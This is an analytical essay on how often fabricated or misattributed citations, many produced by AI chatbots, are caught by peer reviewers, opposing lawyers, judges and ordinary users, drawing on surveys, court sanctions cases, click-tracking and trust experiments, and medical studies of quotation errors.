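People are more passive once a paper is in print. Asked what they would do about a suspicious or clearly fake reference in a published paper, respondents gave 108 answers, of which 48 (44.4%) were to ignore it or to verify it privately and take no action. Some people gave more than one answer, so this isn't a share of respondents. If all 94 answered, between 34 and 48 of them (36% to 51%) would tell neither the authors nor the editors. A fabricated reference that gets through review therefore has a good chance of staying in the literature even after a reader recognises it.

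In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang and colleagues asked 203 reviewers who had published at a leading conference on AI or human–computer interaction what made it hard to check whether citations support the claims in a manuscript. The most common answer was lack of time, which 178 of them (87.7%) named. Other common answers were difficulty finding the relevant passage (63.1%), mental effort (47.3%), an unfamiliar field (43.3%) and lack of access to the cited paper (40.4%).

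The survey is better evidence about misattributed citations than about fabricated ones, because most of these obstacles arise only after the reviewer has found the work. Only 3% to 4% of the people Fang and colleagues invited completed it, and those who did may care more about citations than most. People may also blame lack of time for neglecting a task they consider unimportant. One reviewer told the researchers that checking the literature was "primarily the author's responsibility", and 91.5% of respondents to the *GhostCite* survey also held authors primarily responsible for the authenticity of references.

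Lack of time is a weaker excuse for missing invented references, because three reviewers who divided the 25 minutes of title searches would need about eight minutes each. Conferences don't normally split the searches this way. Each reviewer gets the whole paper and can assume that the authors or another reviewer has checked the references.

Conferences also give reviewers little instruction on checking citations. Fang and colleagues examined the 2026 guidelines of six conferences and found that only ICLR's encouraged reviewers to look up citations, without specifying how many. Of the 188 survey participants who read reviewer guidelines, 95 had seen no mention of checking citations, 79 a brief mention and 14 detailed instructions. Participants more aware of such guidance reported checking a larger share of citations. Better guidelines might therefore help, though conscientious reviewers are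 probably also more likely to read them.

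## Fabricated cases in court filings

Courts are likely to catch more fabricated citations than journals do. A peer reviewer gains nothing by finding an invented reference, but a lawyer who shows that the other side cited an invented precedent undermines the argument that rests on it and may recover some legal fees. Judges also have to read the briefs before they rule, and their law clerks help check the citations.

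Case citations are also easier to look up than most scholarly references. For example, "925 F.3d 1339" means page 1339 of volume 925 in the third series of the *Federal Reporter*, which publishes decisions of the American federal appeals courts. There is a real decision on that page, so anyone who looks it up will find either the named case or a different one. Unpublished decisions are harder to check because many appear only in subscription databases such as Westlaw. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found in *Who Checks the Citations?* that 132 genuine citations in their test material had no match in CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions.

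Up to four people can stop a fabricated case before it influences a ruling: the lawyer who drafts the brief, the lawyer who signs it, the opposing lawyer, and the judge or clerk.

### Mata v. Avianca

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) was the first famous failure and is one of the best documented, because Judge P. Kevin Castel set out what each person had done. Roberto Mata had sued the airline over an injury from a serving cart. Avianca argued that he had sued too late, and his lawyers answered with a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT.

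Steven Schwartz, who drafted the brief, looked up one of the fabricated cases, "Varghese", and couldn't find it. He told the court he had thought it might be unpublished or hard to access, and that he "just never thought it could be made up". Castel noted that this search may have come after the first filing, but Schwartz still submitted the case to the court later. Peter LoDuca, who signed the brief, read none of the cited cases. He checked the brief for "flow" and grammar, and trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, for the rest.

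The other two checks worked. Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases, listed seven of the missing ones, and said the few they had found didn't support the argument. Castel's court searched for the cases itself, couldn't find several, and ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies.

LoDuca did not read Avianca's reply before forwarding it to Schwartz. The two lawyers then filed excerpts of the supposed decisions. ChatGPT had written these too, according to Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. Castel called the legal analysis in "Varghese" gibberish. The plaintiff's name and claim change partway through, and the citation leads to a different case. The lawyers began to admit the truth only ten weeks after Avianca's warning, and Castel fined them and their firm $5,000. The lawyers who defended the firm at the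 sanctions stage also listed three of the fake cases as authorities in their own brief, but caught the mistake themselves.

Avianca's lawyers had unusually good reasons to check the citations, because the fake cases were numerous and concerned the question that would decide the motion. A single invented case on a minor point would have given them much less reason for suspicion.

### Opponents who didn't notice

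In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), an employment dispute, the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the employee's opening brief were fabricated. A few of the cited cases didn't exist, and many others had nothing to do with the point at issue. The employee's lawyer hadn't read them. According to Mixon's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, the lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve his draft and then run it through Claude, Gemini and Grok, but the fabrications remained.

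The employer's lawyers didn't report the fake citations either, and seem to have learned of them from the court. The court fined the employee's lawyer $10,000 but refused to award the employer its legal fees, partly because its lawyers had failed to spot the fakes. LawNext's *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) describes this as possibly the first decision to touch on whether lawyers must detect an opponent's fake citations.

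Most of the bad quotations were attributed to real cases, so searching for the case names would have exposed only a few of the errors. The employer's lawyers also had little need to check every quotation, since the court rejected the employee's arguments on their merits. A lawyer who expects to win can save the client money by answering an argument without checking every case cited for it.

The prospect of recovering fees gives lawyers a reason to check citations, but people who represent themselves can't recover attorney fees in Oregon, as the state's Court of Appeals pointed out in *Williams v. Honl* (2026). They are also less likely than lawyers to have a Westlaw subscription. In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC* (2025), the same court ordered a lawyer whose opponent was representing himself to pay $2,000 for a brief containing fabricated cases.

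When an opponent does check, one discovery can lead to others. In 2026 the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner told a rival, Sullivan & Cromwell, about errors in an emergency motion. According to *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026), Sullivan & Cromwell then conducted a thorough review and reported citation errors in earlier submissions too. The firm had policies and compulsory training on AI, but said its staff hadn't followed the policies when preparing the motion. The review was the best response to errors that occur in clusters, although the earlier ones had apparently gone uncorrected until then.

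Fabrications can also accumulate over a long dispute. In an Oklahoma case described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Before This Court, Artificial Intelligence Is Optional. Actual Intelligence Is Mandatory* (2025), the plaintiffs' lawyers submitted eleven filings, including a request for sanctions, that contained fabricated cases or other false statements of law. The court imposed $6,000 in penalties and made the lawyers pay more than $23,000 of the other side's fees.

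### Corrections with new errors

Finding a fabricated case is useful only if someone removes it and doesn't replace it with another bad citation. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes a failed correction in its disciplinary order *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026).

The lawyers' immigration firm prohibited AI and employed unlicensed law graduates to write its legal arguments. It told the graduates to check their own citations, and the supervising lawyers didn't normally check them again. One opening brief cited two non-existent cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", and attributed invented quotations to two real ones. In their answer, the government's lawyers didn't flag the fake cases.

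Both sides then asked the court to decide the appeal without a hearing. The court refused, and one of the firm's lawyers, William Rounds, discovered the two fake cases while preparing to argue. If the judges had agreed to skip the hearing, the fakes might have stayed in the brief unless the court noticed them.

Rounds told his colleague Mike Sethi, and they assumed that someone had mistyped two real citations. Sethi asked the court to replace "Eduardo" with *Udo v. Garland* and "Lay" with *Lai v. Holder*. Both cases exist, but neither supports the main claim attached to it, so the correction replaced two fabricated citations with misattributed ones. Sethi had cited "Eduardo" to show that reports on conditions in a country can support an asylum claim, but *Udo* mentions such reports only once, to distinguish an earlier case.

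It also left the two invented quotations in place. The judges found those quotations, three more errors in the reply brief, and five citations to non-existent cases in two other briefs Sethi had filed. "Eduardo" appeared again in one of those two briefs. The court imposed fines and suspended both lawyers for six months, mainly because they repeatedly gave false explanations.

Rounds, like Schwartz, had looked for a case, failed to find it, and thought of an innocent reason. A case missing from the *Federal Reporter* should raise more suspicion than a paper missing from one scholarly database, but both men started out believing the case was real. This suggests that a lawyer who expects a case to exist can explain away a search that fails to find it.

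Other lawyers have cited more fake cases after being warned. In a New York foreclosure appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the lender's lawyer spotted six non-existent cases in the opening brief, and the borrower's side responded with more. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* (2026) reports that an Alabama lawyer promised not to repeat the mistake and then cited non-existent cases at the end of the next sentence. These lawyers knew that judges and opponents were watching for fakes, so ignorance can't fully explain what they did.

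### Fabricated cases in a judge's order

A judge's order doesn't go through the same checks as a brief. The losing side can appeal, but by then the order has legal force.

In *State v. Payne*, a Georgia trial court refused a new trial in a murder case. Folsom's *Bogus AI Generated Case Citations* quotes the chief justice of the state's Supreme Court, who told a hearing that the order contained at least five citations to non-existent cases, at least five more to cases that didn't support the point, and three non-existent quotations. A higher court noticed these errors, but many orders never reach a higher court.

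When a real court opinion cites an invented case, that case can also turn up in later searches, as invented papers do in Google Scholar. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how legal databases display these invented cases.

### What Charlotin's database counts

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts information from court documents. His coverage is strongest for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. More than 60% of the American cases involve people representing themselves, according to LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are*.

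The database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Most of this material is fake citations, but the database also covers other inventions, such as false exhibits. An opponent's accusation alone isn't enough to include a case, although Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

A fabricated case therefore gets into the database only if someone notices it, the court discusses it in more than a passing remark, and Charlotin finds the decision. The count can't provide a catch rate because it leaves out every fake that nobody noticed and some that were caught, such as those that an opponent pointed out privately and the lawyer withdrew before any ruling.

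LexBlog's figure, the most reassuring available, has the same limitation. It is one documented hallucination for every 41,000 American cases filed since the start of 2023, but LexBlog warns that the true number of hallucinations is almost certainly higher. The calculation also includes cases in which nobody used AI. In England and Wales, reporters found at least 25 cases affected by undisclosed AI use or other AI problems in 2026 (Bot Mutiny, *England and Wales Courts*, 2026). They searched published judgments, so they could find only what judges had mentioned.

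Charlotin's quarterly totals for 2026 fell from 462 decisions in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the fall mostly to better AI models. He may be right, but the fall is probably smaller than it looks, because he evidently adds many decisions late. In the spring of 2026 he told Scientific American that the total had levelled off at around 350 to 400 decisions a quarter, but the first-quarter total is now 462. The more recent totals will probably rise too.

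Tests of earlier models don't show steady improvement. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 case citations. Early GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25% of their citations, the best GPT-4o model from mid-2024 fabricated 1.23%, and GPT-5.1 fabricated 6.57%. The tests stopped at the end of 2025, so models released since then may still explain the fall. More of the errors may also now be misdescriptions of real cases, which opponents are less likely to notice.

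### Who noticed first

Nobody seems to have published a count of who first noticed each fabricated citation, which would show which check catches the most. Pfefferkorn came close in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (2025), after reading the orders in 114 American cases involving lawyers. The paper covers cases in which the opposing lawyer, the court or both identified the errors, but doesn't separate them. It found that 90% of the firms responsible had 25 lawyers or fewer, and half were lawyers working alone, who may have no colleague to read a brief before they file it.

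Such a tally would set only an upper limit on how often opponents catch fakes. If opponents noticed the fakes first in 60 cases and judges did so in the other 40, the opponents' catch rate would be at most 60%. If both had missed another 100 cases, it would be 30%. Juran's formula for factory inspectors has the same weakness.

To measure the catch rate properly, researchers would have to take a random sample of filings, look up every cited case, and read the court record to see whether anyone had objected. No study appears to have done this. Liu and colleagues identified more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, but all from cases people had already caught. Their software also found more than ten citation errors in appellate briefs filed before 2022, so lawyers were missing small human mistakes before chatbots existed.

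The amount of checking required is one likely reason for the gap. If one filing in 1,000 contains a fabricated case, researchers would need to check about 100,000 filings to find 100 with fabricated cases. They could check fewer by sampling types of filing in which fabricated cases are more common, such as briefs from people representing themselves, but the result would apply only to those types.

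### Law students with AI tools

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with law students that provides some evidence about the first check, made by the person who drafts the document. According to Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, each of 127 students did six tasks, such as a legal memo, a client email and a contract. They did two without AI, two with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, and two with Vincent AI, a vLex tool that draws on a library of legal sources.

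The researchers then counted the hallucinations in the submitted work. The rates below are based on 254 assignments per condition, assuming that every student finished every task.

| Tool | Hallucinations left in submitted work | Per 100 assignments |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 1.6 |
| Vincent AI | 3 | 1.2 |
| o1-preview | 11 | 4.3 |

These counts come from a 2025 draft. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* describes the counted items as made-up facts, which may not all be invented authorities, so the table may overstate the number of invented cases. Some tasks, such as drafting a contract, also gave students little reason to cite a case, which lowers the rate per assignment.

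vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) advertises that Vincent AI produced fewer hallucinations than humans, but a difference of one means nothing. Even the gap between o1-preview and no AI is uncertain. If the two conditions were equally prone to hallucinations, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

The trial doesn't provide a catch rate either, because the published counts exclude hallucinations that students removed before submitting their work. Suppose that o1-preview gave the students 1,000 citations, and that all 11 remaining hallucinations were invented cases. If 1.2% were invented, as in the best GPT-4o result, the students started with 12 and removed one. If 10% were invented, they started with 100 and removed 89. Records of the students' exchanges with the tool would show which figure is closer.

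## Chatbot users who are told to check the answer

Most people who read AI answers have no editor, judge or opposing lawyer to check the references. Chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes, and AI search tools provide links so that users can check the answers. How many bad citations users catch depends first on how many people open the links.

### How often people open the sources

The best measurement of how often people open cited sources comes from 900 American adults who let the Pew Research Center record their web browsing in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary by Google's AI that appears above the ordinary results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) found that people clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of their visits to pages that had one.

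People opened an even smaller share of the individual citations. According to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. If each click opened one of three sources, people opened roughly one cited source in 300.

The 1% is approximate because it rests on about 150 clicks, which the researchers had to infer. They repeated each search in April, collected up to three of the sources in the summary, and checked whether the next page the person had visited was among them. The method may have missed some clicks, because Google may have cited different pages in March. It may also have counted too many, because a visit to a page that appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results counted as a click on the summary. Google has had more than a year to change its summaries since then, and newer public figures are hard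 to find.

People don't open many pages in ordinary searches either. They clicked on a search result in 15% of visits to results pages without an AI summary and in 8% of visits to those with one. The gap remained after Chapekis and colleagues accounted for the length and form of the query, though they note that they can't tell from their data whether the summaries caused it.

The 1% measures how often people click on the citations, not how often they check the answer. Some people may open a source to read more about the subject without looking for the claim in the summary. People who don't click may have compared the summary with the ordinary results, searched again, or already known the answer. The share of answers that people check in some way could therefore be several times higher than 1%.

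### Whether citations raise trust

A citation can affect readers who never open it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. For part of the group, the citations were random web pages that the system had found for other people's questions.

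Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, the researchers estimated that citations raised trust by 0.39 points, or about a sixth of a standard deviation. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, and only slightly higher than with no citations.

Most of the 0.27 gap is probably a chance difference between the groups. Each citation appeared as a number, and people saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over it, which they did for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). In the rest, random and relevant citations looked identical. To explain the whole gap, seeing the addresses would have had to lower trust by almost three points in the answers people checked, but those with random citations still averaged 7.55. The analysis treated each person's ten ratings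 as independent, so the 0.39 is also less certain than it looks.

A much larger experiment supports the main finding. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Adding references with links raised trust on average, and it made no difference whether the references were valid, invented, or broken. The effect was statistically clear for three of the nine questions, including one on inflation, but not for those on vaccines or climate change.

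The two experiments seem to conflict on who opens citations. In the first, people who moved the mouse over a citation trusted the answer less, while Li and Aral found that people who trusted AI answers more clicked more often and spent less time on them. Some people probably click because they doubt an answer, and others because they like it and want to read on.

Checking an AI's answer can lower people's trust in it. In an experiment described in *Chat but Verify*, 477 people used an AI assistant that gave false information, and those who used its verification feature found the information less credible. However, one bad citation may not make people wary of the next answer. Ding and colleagues found no clear fall in trust after people looked at a random citation.

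### What people notice once they look

Opening a source helps, but people still miss errors. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes 30 occasions when participants checked the sources ChatGPT gave them. Seven times they answered correctly when ChatGPT was wrong, and four times they kept its wrong answer. If ChatGPT was right the other 19 times, participants caught 64% of the errors they checked, but 11 errors are too few for a reliable rate.

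One reason is that people look for agreement with an answer they have already read. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants accepted a single source that agreed with the chatbot as enough proof, and those who opened more outside pages were not more accurate. Some asked the same chatbot to confirm its own answer. Someone who asks a chatbot to confirm a fabricated reference may get a more detailed fabrication, as the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* did when they had to provide the cases.

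Quotations can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, sometimes with an explanation from ChatGPT. Many who accepted a wrong explanation said it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the retrieved passages. On the claims ChatGPT got wrong, people who had only the passages did little better than the baseline (54% correct compared with 49%), although these claims may have been unusually hard.

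### Warnings

Early results on warnings were mildly encouraging. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had 419 people rate the accuracy of GPT-3.5's answers from 1 to 5. The researchers had the model write some false answers on purpose. For one question, the true answer was that the sun looks white from space, the subtly false answer was pale violet, and the blatantly false answer was neon green. Half of the participants saw a warning that the answers might be inaccurate.

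| Kind of answer | Average rating without the notice | With the notice |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Blatantly false | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The notice made people slightly more doubtful of false answers without making them doubt true ones. Even with the notice, they rated the subtly false answers above the middle of the scale. They judged each answer by how it read, so the experiment doesn't show whether a notice makes people look anything up.

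Later trials of general warnings found no effect on what people do. Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases and then showed them advice, supposedly from ChatGPT, that contradicted their diagnosis. Half of the students also saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students who saw the notice changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't. The odds ratio was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59), so the trial could have missed a sizeable effect in either direction. The students also gave the advice unusually little weight even without the notice, so the notice could not have reduced it much.

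*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people who read a misleading article written by AI. A simple disclaimer had no effect. A stronger advance warning made people trust AI less in general, but it did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning.

A specific warning worked better in a Boston University study described by Scientific American. The researchers warned some students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and others that it struggles with complex mathematics, then gave them related tasks to do with ChatGPT. Students warned about summaries were significantly more likely to verify ChatGPT's work on that task. The mathematics warning had no significant effect, and few students checked those answers. Some said they already trusted AI to do mathematics,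 and some blamed the time limit, which the researchers had included to imitate a real deadline.

This result is the most relevant to misattributed citations. A general notice applies equally to every answer, so it gives users no reason to check one over another. A specific warning points to the answers most worth checking, but it seems to fail when it contradicts what people believe about computers. Scientific American doesn't report how large the increase was or how many errors the extra checking caught.

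Longer instruction doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave some school students a text on how ChatGPT works and where it fails. Students in the experiment accepted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions for mathematical puzzles, and the text did not reduce that rate. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI. Those who could consult a version of ChatGPT with planted errors scored lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who could consult one without them. The trial had no untrained group, so it shows that the training didn't fully protect doctors from the errors, but not whether it helped.

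### Cognitive surrender

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They tested it in three experiments with 1,372 people, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). Participants solved puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

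Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. They followed its advice 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong.

The 80% figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because some would have given the same wrong answer without it. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, so a wrong chatbot lowered the share solved by about 14 percentage points. People with the chatbot were also more confident (77% against 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

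In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. The table covers only puzzles where people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer.

| Participants | Followed the wrong answer | Rejected it and solved the puzzle | Rejected it but were still wrong |
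|---|---|---|---|
| All three experiments | 73% | 20% | 7% |
| With a 30-second limit | 80% | 6% | 14% |
| With payment and feedback | 58% | 37% | 5% |

In the third experiment, payment and feedback raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 20% to 42%. They also made people slightly more likely to follow correct answers, so people got better at telling the two apart, rather than just more suspicious. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it can't show which mattered more. Users checking real citations rarely get payment or feedback.

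Participants could check the chatbot's answers only by solving the puzzles themselves, which many couldn't do. That is more like judging whether a cited article supports a claim than like looking up its title.

### Automation bias and runs of correct answers

Long before chatbots, psychologists studied the related problem of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. It can make people follow bad advice or overlook a problem that the machine didn't flag. Shaw and Nave see cognitive surrender as broader, because the person stops reasoning about the question altogether. Either way, nobody opens the source to check a bad citation.

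High stakes don't necessarily stop people from deferring to a machine. Scientific American describes a simulation of drone warfare in which people classified images as civilians or enemy combatants and decided whether to fire a missile. Their first judgements were mostly correct. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and people changed their minds in most cases where it disagreed. The researchers believed participants took the task seriously, though everyone knew no real missile would be fired.

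A run of correct answers gives people a reason to check less, and the errors they miss make the run look longer than it is. Suppose one citation in 20 is bad, and a user opens a tenth of the citations and recognises 80% of the bad ones among them. The user will find one bad citation in every 250:

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.004

The tool seems 99.6% accurate to this user, but it is actually 95% accurate. If the user opens even fewer sources as a result, the tool will seem even more accurate. Diligent users can be misled too. Someone who opens 20 citations and would recognise any bad one still has a 36% chance of finding no bad ones (0.95²⁰).

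There is little direct evidence that people check fewer citations over time. Ding and colleagues expected a decline as participants went through ten questions, but found no clear change. Participants typically finished in 17 minutes, which is probably too short for a habit to form. A study of real users would need to follow them for months.

### Checking only what matters

Low coverage may be sensible. *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024) reports that ChatGPT users found checking so laborious that it undercut the reason for using the tool, and raises the question of why they wouldn't go straight to a search engine. A check is worth making only if

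chance the answer is wrong × chance the check reveals it × cost of the mistake > cost of the check

If 10% of answers are wrong and a one-minute check catches 80% of errors, the user should check only when a mistake would waste more than 12.5 minutes. If only 1% of answers are wrong, the threshold rises to about two hours. By this reasoning, people should check less as AI improves, and few should open a source to confirm a film's release date.

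People who check few citations overall can therefore still have a much higher catch rate for important claims. Suppose someone receives 1,000 cited answers in a year, of which 20 affect an important decision, and checks the citations for ten of those 20 and no others. Their coverage is 1% overall, as in Pew's data, but 50% for important answers. If they recognise 80% of the bad citations they check and act on all of those, their catch rate is 40% for important answers and 0.8% overall.

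The Wharton experiment partly supports this view, since people rejected more wrong answers when they were paid for accuracy. The medical students' reluctance to change a diagnosis also shows that people don't defer to AI on everything. But Ding and colleagues found no difference in checking between political, factual and complex questions, although their participants had nothing at stake. The lawyers who filed invented cases had a great deal at stake and still didn't check. People also check where they expect errors, and the Boston students' faith in ChatGPT's mathematics shows that these expectations can be hard to change.

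The calculation also assumes that the person who decides whether to check is the one a mistake would harm. This is true of a student looking up a medicine for personal use, but when someone pastes an AI answer into a report, much of the harm from a mistake falls on its readers. Selective checking probably raises the catch rate for important claims, but these studies don't show by how much.

Existing research is poorly suited to answering that question. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and distinguished between doubting an answer, verifying it and relying on it. It classified all 18 as examining reliance, but only six as examining verification. None compared high-risk and low-risk subjects in the same experiment.

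A browsing panel like Pew's could supply the missing data if it saved each AI answer as the user saw it. For a sample of the answers, users would rate how much depended on each one. Software would record whether they opened the cited source and reached the relevant passage. Independent readers would then judge whether each citation supported its claim, and the researchers would ask users what they did with the answer. The researchers could then calculate coverage, detection and action rates separately for important and trivial claims.

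Such a study would have to be large. If people open 1% of citations and a fifth of citations are bad, researchers would need about 100,000 citations to observe people opening 200 bad ones. AI companies already have click records on that scale, but they don't have the users' ratings of importance.

Detection alone would be easier to measure. University of Michigan Library's *Fake It ’Til You Make It* describes two chemistry courses in which students wrote essays with chatbots and had to check every reference the chatbot suggested, after a lecture that warned them about fabricated ones. If librarians checked the same references independently, an assignment like this would show how many bad citations people catch when they have to check every reference, but not how many references they would check by choice.

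## Real sources that do not say what they are cited for

A checker has to read the source to catch most misattributed citations. Looking up every reference, as the Michigan chemistry students had to, exposes few of them, because the cited work exists and its details can all match the record.

Tools that prevent fabricated citations can still cite real papers for claims those papers don't make. Tay checked 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two AI search tools for academic papers, and found none fabricated. Such tools retrieve real papers first, and ordinary code can then confirm that each citation in the answer points to one of them. That check doesn't establish that the answer represents the paper correctly, or even that the claim came from that paper rather than another retrieved one.

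### Four ways to misuse a source

Sometimes the source doesn't make the claim at all. Lori Will, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, described an example in *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock* (2025). A motion cited the *Terramar* case to show that the court has broad discretion over discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. *Terramar* was about a motion to dismiss and did not involve discovery. The claim is probably good law, so a reader who knew the subject might agree with it and not suspect the citation.

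The same motion attributed an invented quotation to the *Deutsch* case, "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery." This is the easiest kind of misattribution to expose, because a checker who has the decision can search it for the exact words. When a false claim about a source isn't presented as a quotation, the checker has no exact phrase to search for and has to read until satisfied that the point isn't there in other words.

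An overstated claim is stronger than the source supports, as when an author turns "rare" into "never". An author can also report a finding correctly but leave out the conditions under which it holds. Both errors are easy to miss because a search for the claim's key words leads to a passage that seems to match. The checker also has to look at how strong the original wording was and whom or what it covered.

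### Errors in print before chatbots

Medical researchers have been counting these errors since 1985. They look up the works cited in published articles and judge whether each one supports the text. They call the mismatches "quotation errors", although few involve quotation marks. A major error seriously misrepresents the source. In one early example, an article claimed that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. A minor error does not undermine the main point, as when an article referred to "42 patients" and the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

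Two researchers at the University of Cologne have pooled these studies twice, in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) and *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025).

| | 2015 analysis | 2025 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 28 | 46 |
| Items checked | 7,321 references | 32,074 quotations |
| All errors (95% confidence interval) | 25.4% (19.5–32.4) | 16.9% (14.1–20.0) |
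| Major errors | 11.9% (8.4–16.6) | 8.0% (6.4–10.0) |
| Minor errors | 11.5% (8.3–15.7) | 7.8% (5.7–10.5) |

The lower rate in 2025 doesn't mean that authors became more careful. Many of the studies divided the number of errors by the number of references, but an article cites each reference 1.56 times on average and can get it wrong each time. Ten errors among 50 references give a rate of 20%, but the article cites those references 78 times, so the corrected rate is 13%. When Baethge and Jergas applied this correction to the 28 older studies, the total fell from 25.4% to 17.0%. They found no trend in the error rate since the 1980s. Mogull (2017) made a similar correction in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* and found a rate of 14.5% for original research articles.

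The true rate may be somewhat higher than 17%. For 22 of the 46 studies, Baethge and Jergas had to estimate how many times the articles cited their references, and those studies had an average error rate of 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for the other 24. Rates also vary widely between individual studies, from 6.7% to 83% in the 2015 analysis, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as an error. For example, many count it as an error to cite a review article for a finding that another paper first reported.

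At these rates, a manuscript with 60 cited claims would contain about ten errors, five of them major. Fabricated references are far rarer in print. İlter found them at a rate of 0.14% in survey papers on language models. Major misattributions in medicine are more than 50 times as common, although the two figures cover different fields and count different things.

Most of the audited articles had passed peer review. As with fabricated references, nobody knows how many errors the submitted manuscripts contained, but the published error rate is high enough to limit the share that reviewers and editors could have caught. If they corrected half of the errors and changed nothing else, 34% of cited claims must have been wrong at submission. If they caught 80%, the figure would be 85%, or about half if authors deleted the faulty claims instead of correcting them. Both figures are hard to believe.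 Even if a third of cited claims were wrong at submission, journals would have caught only about half of the errors, and the real catch rate is probably much lower.

Authors don't seem to do this check reliably either. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* mentions an estimate that 80% of authors do not read the full text of the papers they cite. Journals with higher impact factors tend to have lower error rates, but the correlation is weak (−0.25).

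### A five-sentence letter about hospital patients

The best-known case of misattribution began in 1980, when Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University Medical Center published a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to a 2017 *BMJ* editorial by William Becker, a physician at Yale, the letter had five sentences and reported a low rate of addiction among 39,946 hospital patients, about a third of whom had received narcotics. Porter and Jick concluded that addiction was rare in medical patients with no history of it. They had no data on people who took opioids at home, often for months or years.

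In 2017 a Canadian group led by Leung examined 608 publications that had cited the letter. Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* gives the main results. In 72% of cases, the authors cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids. In 81% of cases (491 publications, according to The Washington Times (2017)), they didn't mention that the patients were in hospital. At least 53% must therefore have done both:

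0.72 + 0.81 − 1 = 0.53

Most of these authors left out a qualification. Some also overstated the finding. According to CBS News, one wrote that patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction".

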